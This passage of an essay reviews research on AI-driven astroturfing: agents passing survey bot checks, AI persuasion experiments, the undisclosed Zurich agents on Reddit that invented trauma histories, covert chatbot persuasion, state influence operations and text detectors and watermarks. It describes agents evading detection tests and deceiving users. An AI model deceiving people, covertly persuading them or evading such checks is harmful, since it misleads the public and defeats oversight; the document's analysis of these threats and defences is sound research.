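The main dispute is whether an agent would get into the sample. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for his experiments directly from the language model, without the layer that fills in a survey page, which he demonstrated separately. He concedes that an attacker would need accounts on a survey panel, a standing pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, and that the panel would have to select those accounts for the right poll.

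In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing a check in one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel that tracks each member's identity, device and behaviour over many surveys, and that nobody has shown an agent doing the latter. They also complain that Westwood withholds his code. In his October 2025 manuscript, Westwood offers the analysis code and withholds only the scripts that submit answers, which seems a reasonable precaution. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply.

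In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave a survey with 12 detection tests to respondents from seven online platforms. They also watched 211 people take it in person to measure how often humans fail the tests. Five tests separated people from agents well, including typing rhythm, instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and tasks too hard for most humans.

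| Who took the survey | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0% |
| Agents whose designers did not know the tests | 100% |
| One agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% (four tests; it did not attempt the fifth) |

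People who paste in text or look up an answer can also fail, so the platform figures can't be read as counts of agents. Prolific's rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people tested in person, but rates vary enough across platforms to matter to anyone buying a cheap poll. Westwood was right about attention checks, which were among the tests that caught almost no agents. However, an agent using an enhanced version of his prompt failed the five better tests every time it ran without human help.

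The agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common because they would lose money. That holds for people who take surveys for the pay, but a propagandist isn't trying to make a profit, and 52 answers would cost about $324 at that price. The accounts would be harder to get than the money, so a panel's enrolment procedures matter more than any question in the survey.

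### Real people who write with AI

A fabricated participant is a different problem from a real one who gets help with the writing. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer such questions. These are real people with their own votes, so their pasted answers may misrepresent how they think but do not add imaginary voters to a poll.

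People abroad can also be mistaken for bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman traced one set of apparently automated responses to people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment. A poll of Americans should exclude such respondents, even though no AI was involved.

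The same split appears in public consultations. The lead generators in the net neutrality case stole real people's names without using a language model. In Britain, by contrast, a service called Objector uses AI to scan planning applications for grounds to object and to write letters and speeches for residents. *SB 1159* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) discusses the service. Objector's customers are real neighbours with real objections, and a person who writes poorly or has a disability may need such help to take part at all, but the service can still overwhelm a planning office with paperwork.

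California's SB 1159, which Cabaldon introduced and the governor signed on 30 September 2026, draws the line between banned and permitted uses of AI in roughly the right place. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. It allows people to use AI for their own submissions if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". The committee had proposed adding both provisions in June. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the earlier version because they thought it would hinder participation without doing much about fraud.

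The air district case helped motivate the law, but if Clevinger is telling the truth about not using AI there, the ban would not have applied to it, even if every letter was forged.

### Confirming, sampling and weighing

The most direct defence against the use of stolen names is to ask the named people whether they sent the letters. The Southern California check failed because hardly anyone answered. If a tenth of the letters in a batch are forged, five random replies have only a 41% chance of including a forgery, while 50 have a more than 99% chance. An agency might get 50 replies if it telephoned people, or wrote to them while the issue was still in the news, but it would also need to do this before the vote. The district contacted 172 people by email or other means, and was still considering a "more aggressive" method nine months after its board had decided.

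Requiring people to confirm a comment when they submit it avoids the problem of low response, because unconfirmed comments don't enter the record. The district is considering human verification for every comment. Emailing a confirmation link would stop someone from using a stranger's real email address, but an operator can open mailboxes for invented people, so a stronger check needs proof of identity or something like a personhood credential. Each stronger check also deters some genuine participants. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on online consultation, suggests asking only for a ZIP code because people worry about data leaks. People can easily provide one, but this would do little to stop an operator with a marketing database, which usually contains addresses.

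The strongest protection for polls is to choose the respondents instead of letting them volunteer. In address-based sampling, a pollster draws households at random from a list of postal addresses and invites them by mail. A thousand fake panel accounts would not help an operator, because none of them would receive an invitation. Westwood thinks such polls are probably immune to this kind of attack, and that panels with open enrolment are the most exposed. A person who receives an invitation could still have a chatbot answer the survey, but could submit only one household's response. The method is slow and expensive, which is why so many researchers moved to online panels.

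A regulator that wants to know what the public thinks could use this method and commission a random survey. Comments would then serve mainly to bring facts and arguments to the agency's attention, which they do better. Repeating an argument 20,000 times doesn't make it stronger, so if an agency answers each distinct argument once, an operator has little to gain from volume. Federal rulemaking already works this way in principle. Elected board members, however, have good reason to care how many of their constituents object, and the board that voted in Southern California was of this kind.

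Weighing arguments also takes more work now than it did in 2017. Eight million copies of one paragraph can be sorted in minutes, but a model can write thousands of letters that each raise a slightly different point, and someone has to work out which points are new. Personal testimony is even harder to assess, because it is evidence only if the people it describes exist. Some of Weiss's comments described what the Medicaid change would do to a family, and an official who ignored the count and read for substance might have taken them more seriously than the rest. The ghost-written speeches prepared for the UN Human Rights Council relied on the same trust in a witness, so an agency still has to check who is speaking when it receives personal testimony.

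## How far such campaigns change opinion

A campaign aimed at public opinion can fail in more ways than one aimed at officials or pollsters, because the general public doesn't have to read what it receives. Hardly anyone may read the campaign's text, and those who do may not be persuaded by it or by the impression that many others agree. Some operators also seem to hope to reach people indirectly, by planting material that chatbots will repeat. Researchers have mostly studied readership, the persuasiveness of the text, the effect of apparent agreement and repetition by chatbots separately, and a strong result on one is little evidence about the others.

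### Arguing with a willing listener

In long text conversations, current models persuade people better than human experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group discussed a non-political topic with ChatGPT. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

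| Persuader | Shift toward the argued position, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. An agent posing as an ordinary citizen would need similar limits, because no person can write that much so quickly. It would lose its advantage over the debaters, but these figures suggest it would still have about twice the effect of an ordinary online worker.

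The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

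Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. To influence a vote, a campaign would have to reach people shortly beforehand or keep reaching them.

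These participants had also agreed to the conversation, and the researchers paid them for it. Few people will let a stranger on the internet spend 14 minutes trying to change their mind about a policy.

### Arguing with people who came for something else

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of chatbot arguments that users had not asked for. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one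 of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

On a three-question scale, the covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments moved it by 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the covert effect on that question could be zero.

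The chatbot seldom got a chance to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked a topic with links to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered it.

The rarity of these arguments doesn't fully explain the covert chatbots' small effect. Passing remarks may also be a weak way to change people's minds. Among people whose chatbot did argue its assigned side, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below that of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. Covert conversations had a median of 54 words in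 sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones.

The 1-to-21 comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because participants in the open conversation answered immediately afterwards, while many in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of actually hearing an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the people in it were not a random subset, but the result is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasive effects fade.

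Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they knew they were in a study. The researchers had kept their instructions restrained, so a more aggressive company might have a larger effect, at a greater risk of exposure.

The experiment tested a chatbot's influence on its own users, who give it their trust and attention. A fake account in a comment thread usually gets neither, but its operator can choose threads where people are already arguing about the campaign's subject and pretend to be one of them.

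### The undisclosed agents on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment that came very close to real astroturfing and caused a scandal. Without telling users or moderators, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One model guessed each target's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, and other models generated 16 candidate replies. An AI judge chose one, which an account posted after a random delay.

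Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) gives publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. The Zurich researchers withdrew a draft paper that put the agents' success rate at three to six times that of human commenters. That figure is hard to interpret anyway, because people come to this forum prepared to change their minds, a delta is partly a courtesy, and some of the users who awarded deltas may have been bots.

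The study drew serious ethical objections because nobody had consented to take part and the forum prohibited undisclosed automation. Agents had claimed to be trauma survivors and counsellors, and had been instructed not to prioritise ethics. The researchers informed the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the public on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning.

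According to Jaidka and Ahmed's chronology, the experiment had finished before anyone outside the team knew about it, although they write in their abstract that the backlash halted it.

Jaidka and Ahmed then used a Llama model to label the tactics in 1,532 comments that the moderators had released. About 43% of the comments claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 65% appealed to personal experience, all of it invented, since a language model wrote the comments. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or studies, which Jaidka and Ahmed say is far more than human commenters on the forum do. But their figures for humans come from earlier studies of other threads, so topic or method may explain part of the difference.

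The analysis describes what the agents wrote but does not test which tactics worked. It also can't compare models, because the released comments aren't labeled with the model that wrote them. The most useful finding for defending a forum is probably how often the agents invented personal histories, since readers have no way to check a stranger's account of his own trauma as they could a cited study.

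### Getting seen

The best evidence on reach predates language models. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed Americans several times during the 2016 election campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and the exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, who needed little persuasion. Posts from ordinary news media and American politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

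The study covers only Twitter, and it observed exposure instead of assigning it at random, so it can't rule out a small effect or one that worked through other channels. But it does show that a count of millions of impressions can be accurate and still misleading, because most of them may have gone to a small group of people who already agreed.

Language models make text cheaper to produce, but these accounts lacked readers more than they lacked text. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a Russian-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted AI tools. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The experiment gave participants the articles to read, so it did not test whether the site could attract readers itself.

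The batch of posts whose views ranged from 57 to over 150,000 came from a user linked to the Rybar network, in an operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food". Follower counts can't fully explain that range, since the most successful account got about one view for every four followers and the least successful about one for every 15. The larger account may have had more active followers, or X's recommendations may have favoured it. The same user's plans for campaigns in Africa included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had a planned budget of up to $600,000 a year, of which text would have been a tiny part.

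Accounts without an established audience tend to end up replying to one another. In "Nine—emdash Line", an operation of Chinese origin, OpenAI found that the only replies to a post often came from the operators' other accounts.

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got much further by working through people and institutions. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", was built around the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank that presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora. The centre had real employees under a fictitious leader, Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the employees appear to have done their research in good faith, without knowing that they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was their original work.

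*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to keep their superiors informed and to write forged documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another fake, in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

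OpenAI rated "Dark Clark" Five on the Breakout Scale. An official denial is good evidence that a claim spread widely enough to worry a government, but much weaker evidence that people believed it. None of the published accounts includes a survey of Bolivians.

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. When an editor accepts an article, it gains the outlet's audience and reputation, which even a large number of new accounts can't provide. Publication in these outlets earned the operation a Four, but the articles often drew little reaction, so an outlet's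 follower count is a poor measure of how many people read them.

OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". AI made some of the work easier, but the operations reached their audiences through unwitting staff and editors.

### Apparent agreement

Synthetic consensus depends on people following a crowd, and psychologists have repeatedly shown that they do. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. They conformed much less often when even one actor gave the right answer, which suggests that a few real dissenters in a thread could considerably weaken a fake majority's influence.

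*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested a situation closer to astroturfing than Asch's experiments, in which participants sat in a room with the majority and had to answer aloud. The study gave randomly chosen comments on a real news-sharing site a single fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The next person to see such a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

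This is strong evidence, drawn from more than 100,000 comments, that one false signal can snowball. But the outcome measured was a comment's score, and a person can vote on a comment without changing her view of the subject. Neither experiment tested whether hundreds of fake citizens can change a political opinion over several months.

Researchers have turned to simulation partly because nobody could ethically run that experiment on an unsuspecting public. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a social platform with 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 campaign operators, all driven by an open-weight model. They ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matched baseline that had the same civilians but no operators. Their measure, directional lift, is

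lift = (change with operators) − (change without operators),

with the sign set so that a positive number means movement in the direction the campaign wanted. On a scale from 0 to 10, the lift was 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects, and 0.34 for a campaign to reduce trust in public institutions.

All three results were highly significant, with p-values below 0.001. That means the simulation reliably produces a difference. The size of the difference depends on a formula that the researchers wrote. Whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, his opinion moves by

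Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ.

Here p is how persuasive a language-model judge thinks the post is, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is how easily he changes his mind. The weight r shrinks when he sees the same post repeatedly, λ is an update rate for the topic, d is the direction of the argument, and γ is the judge's confidence. Doubling λ would roughly double the movement, unless opinions reached the end of the scale or civilians began to behave differently as a result. We therefore can't infer from the lift how far real people would move, because movement per post is one of the inputs. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

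In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of such a formula to simulate 200 Reddit users, with profiles based on real posting histories. They then added 80 agents that argued against the initial majority for 50 rounds.

| Topic | Position the agents argued | Share holding it without agents | Share with agents | Change (points) |
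|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

The range of effects in the paper's introduction, 12.5 to 33.2 points, omits feminism, where the agents converted almost nobody. He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the initial consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. But without agents, 89.4% of the simulated users ended up in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism, so they can't mean the size of the majority by strength.

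On the abortion topic, five or 20 agents among the 200 users had no detectable effect, and the effect first appeared at 40. Yet in another test, a single agent in a group of 50 raised the opposing share from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts. Visibility probably explains some of this difference, which fits the evidence from real platforms. The threshold of 40 is therefore specific to one set-up, and platforms could not use it as a general warning level.

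The simulated users are the main weakness. A language model writes its next post based on the text in front of it, so filling that text with opposing arguments is likely to change the output whether or not a person would be moved. Simulated users also don't get bored or close the app. Even without any agents, 81% of the simulated users in the Brexit discussion ended up with no discernible position, which is implausibly high for a real discussion of Brexit. He and colleagues checked that their agents could reproduce patterns in real users' stances, but not that the agents responded to a coordinated campaign as people would.

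Simulations like these are more useful for studying the campaign than for studying its audience. The researcher knows exactly which simulated accounts are fake and can test whether a detector finds them.

### Planted text and chatbots

If the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network is really aimed at software, it could influence chatbots in two ways. A developer might train a model on its articles, and the model would then repeat their claims. Or a chatbot with web search might find an article while answering a question and cite it. The second problem is easier to fix, because a company can quickly block a site from its search results but may have to retrain a model to remove what the model has learned.

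In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published *A Well-Funded Moscow-Based Global "News" Network Has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims spread by the network, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Some questions were neutral, but others assumed that the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Such questions are a fair way to look for weaknesses, but they make the overall rate a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see these claims.

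Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their test of four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed. They argue that the chatbots cited these sites mainly because of "data voids", subjects that hardly any reliable source has covered. On this view, the chatbots searched for obscure stories that only Pravda sites mentioned, and had not absorbed Russian claims in training.

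The data-void explanation seems more likely for most cases where a chatbot links to the network, since a link usually means that the chatbot has just run a search. Models may also have absorbed some of the network's content in training. To test for that, a researcher would have to ask models the same questions with search switched off, and ideally compare versions trained before and after the articles appeared. Neither audit did this. Commercial chatbots also change every few months, so rates from 2025 are a poor guide to current ones.

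A data void also limits the damage, because few people usually ask about something that no reliable source has covered. Even questions about elections are uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. The risk is greatest when a false story suddenly becomes popular and people start asking chatbots about it before any journalist has checked it. A fact-check published that day would help more than one published a week later, because chatbots would have another source to find while people were still asking.

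## Recognising machine-written text

A fact-check addresses only one claim, and many campaign posts make no checkable claim. Platforms and public bodies have therefore looked for signs in the text itself that a machine wrote it. A detector can classify any text by its wording, without the model developer's cooperation. If the developer does cooperate, it can have its model put a watermark into the text, which anyone with the secret key can then test for.

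### Judging from the wording

Developers train classifiers on texts they have labelled as human-written or machine-written. GPTZero and Pangram sell such classifiers, and the newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram's into its service, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

Other methods need no labelled examples. They measure how predictable a text is to a language model, usually starting from its perplexity:

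perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Here T is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes, and pᵢ is the probability that the scoring model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models mostly pick words to which other language models would also give a high probability. Binoculars, a well-known perplexity-based method, compares the predictions of two models to allow for text whose subject would make it surprising whether a person or a machine wrote it.

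Both approaches are less reliable on short posts, because an average over 25 tokens is about four times as noisy as one over 400. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tests detectors on single social media posts and reports their AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written post higher than a random human-written one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

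| Detector | The study's own posts | Fox8-23, an older set of bot posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Binoculars (predictability) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| OSM-Det (classifier trained earlier on social media) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa classifier trained on the study's own posts | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The predictability methods did little better than guessing on the older posts. The new classifier scores very well, but not on posts from a different source. AUC also overstates how well a detector performs when it has to avoid false alarms. If the scores of human and machine posts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts catches about 62% of machine-written ones with an AUC of 0.97 and about 6% with an AUC of 0.71.

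An operator's posts usually come from a different source than the detector's training data. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, using open models, commercial models and models they adapted. Detection worked when the detector's developers knew the generating model and could use it. Detection dropped dramatically under the more realistic assumption that an attacker would keep an adapted model private, and a test with human readers confirmed the drop.

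Evidence on languages other than English is thinner. The largest test set for social media, MultiSocial, covers 22 languages and five platforms. *CrisisFake* (2026) notes that how well a detector works on other platforms depends partly on the platform it was trained on. Binoculars reached an AUC of 0.71 on posts from MultiSocial, but this overall figure doesn't show how well it works on local posts in Nairobi or Prague. Comparing languages is hard because, as *CEAID* (2025) points out, MultiSocial has different numbers of samples for each language. An older set of news articles in 11 languages has training examples in only three.

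Detectors can also flag text that a person wrote and AI polished. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Pangram's own report that its current detector does this with some peer reviews. Such a flag is defensible if the aim is to find any text whose wording AI influenced, but a platform looking for fake citizens would count it as a mistake.

### Errors on non-native writers

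People who write in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which makes their text predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a study, first published in 2023, in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as machine-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

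*Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that differences in subject or in a field's conventions may explain part of such gaps. Liang and colleagues partly ruled this out by changing only the vocabulary. Detectors flagged fewer of the exam essays after ChatGPT made their wording sound more native, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. The detectors therefore penalised plain wording, and a non-native writer could avoid being flagged by using AI.

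Those detectors are old, and newer ones may do better on long texts. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This is less reassuring for social media platforms than for universities, because nearly every social media post is under 300 words. In countries where people argue about politics in a second language, using such a detector to protect debate could exclude real citizens from it.

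### How a watermark works

A watermark avoids guessing about style. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the green-list scheme, the easiest to follow, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. Before the model picks a token, software combines the preceding token or tokens with a secret key to produce a number.
2. The software uses this number to sort the vocabulary at random into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ.
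3. The software raises the model's score for every green token by the same amount, and the model draws its next token as usual.
4. Later, a detector with the key rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the prompt.

If green tokens together have a 50% probability at some position, raising their scores by 2 multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.4, which brings their probability to 88%. If a single red token already has a 99% probability, the same increase raises the combined probability of the green tokens from at most 1% to at most about 7%. Predictable text, such as code or a short factual answer, therefore carries only a weak watermark.

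A person who has never seen the key should hit green tokens at about the rate γ, by chance. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test that compares the count with chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. The numerator is how far G exceeds the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of G if each token were an independent coin toss. A common threshold is z = 4, which chance alone would reach about three times in 100,000, as *REMARK-LLM* (2023) notes.

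If γ = 0.5, a 25-token post would contain an average of 12.5 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The threshold, four standard deviations above the average, is 22.5, so at least 23 tokens (92%) must be green to reach it. A 200-token text would contain an average of 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. Its threshold is 128.3, so at least 129 tokens (about 65%) must be green.

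This difference matters a great deal for social media. If the watermark raises the green share to 75% and tokens are independent, only about 3% of watermarked 25-token posts reach the threshold, while practically every 200-token text does. A provider can strengthen the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z above 5 from as few as 35 tokens with a generation method that compares several continuations at once. But favouring green tokens more strongly generally makes the text less natural, which a company selling a writing tool will want to avoid.

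### The watermarks in use

Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini products since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that it changes how the software draws tokens from the model's probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. The software draws several candidate tokens, gives each a pseudorandom score based on the key and the preceding tokens, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. The detector recalculates the scores and averages them.

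A simple version with one round shows where the signal comes from. A keyed coin toss gives each possible token a score of 0 or 1. The model then draws two candidates, and the one with the higher score wins. If the candidates are different tokens, at least one has a score of 1 three times out of four, so the winner's average score is 0.75 instead of 0.5. If they are the same token, the average stays at 0.5. Across all possible keys, each token still wins as often as the model would have picked it.

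Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. The watermark changed prose no more than sampling the text again would have, and detection was close to chance on code. They could not test Gemini or Claude because no public tool could check either model's output for the watermark.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers Anthropic's current models and several older ones, worldwide. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy, and announced a watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to switch it on within weeks for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, where the law now requires marking. Business customers who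 build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere. Few of the operators in OpenAI's misuse reports appear to work from the EU, so the EU default would probably miss most of them. Mistral, a French developer, published its own scheme in December in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. The scheme detected 91–95% of watermarked 256-token texts at a target false positive rate of 0.1% (the share of genuine items wrongly flagged).

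At a target rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found textGrain in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but it did substantially worse on mathematics. Rewriting weakens both watermarks and classifiers. In OpenAI's tests, changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. TextGrain may be particularly sensitive to rewriting. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that in long, fairly predictable texts, a larger share of the watermark has to survive editing to be detected than with Gumbel-max, an older scheme. Their result holds as texts grow very long, so it doesn't give a detection rate for an ordinary post.

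### When a watermark detector accuses the wrong text

The formula's rate of three false alarms in 100,000 depends on green tokens occurring independently in human writing, but people repeat phrases. If the key happens to put "the" on the green list after "of", everybody who writes "of the" gains a green token each time. A provider that uses one key for all its text will keep overcounting green tokens in the same phrases.

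Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarking schemes on text without a watermark, with each detector set to flag 1% of it. For the green-list scheme, around one key in ten flagged more than 1.5% of ordinary web text. The average across all keys was below 1%, so an evaluation that reported only the average would have missed the keys that flagged too much.

The SynthID-Text detector that Google's researchers recommend has no formula for how often it will flag unwatermarked text by chance, so its threshold has to be set using sample texts. When Dao and colleagues set the threshold on web text, it held for similar web text, but the detector wrongly flagged over a third of a collection of Python code, averaged across watermark keys. They suspect that the companies use this version but could not confirm it, because the deployed detectors are not public. Swahili posts full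 of hashtags may differ from the sample texts as much as Python code does, so a platform would need to measure the error rate on its own posts before relying on the detector.

For schemes that have a formula, replacing a target rate α with α²/4 (0.0025% for a target of 1%) removed every bad key in these tests. For most schemes, detection fell only slightly on 1,000-token texts, but it fell more on short ones.

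### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of what it flags if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a campaign wrote 1% of a million posts, and a detector has 90% recall, meaning it finds 90% of the campaign's posts, and a 1% false positive rate. It correctly flags 9,000 of the campaign's 10,000 posts, but it also flags 9,900 of the other 990,000. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%, so a platform that deleted every flagged post would delete more of the other posts than campaign posts.

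| A million posts | Campaign posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign wrote 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Campaign wrote 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Campaign wrote 1%, and honest people used AI for 5% of the rest | 9,000 | 53,955 | 14% |
| Campaign wrote 1%, all in 25-token posts with a green-list watermark and a threshold of z = 4 | about 320 | about 10 | 97% |

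The last row assumes a 75% green share, tokens that are independent of one another, and no honest users of the same model. These assumptions favour the watermark, and under them its flags are almost never wrong, but it misses 97% of the campaign. The other rows are also optimistic, because classifier tests on unfamiliar posts suggest a recall far below 90% at that false positive rate.

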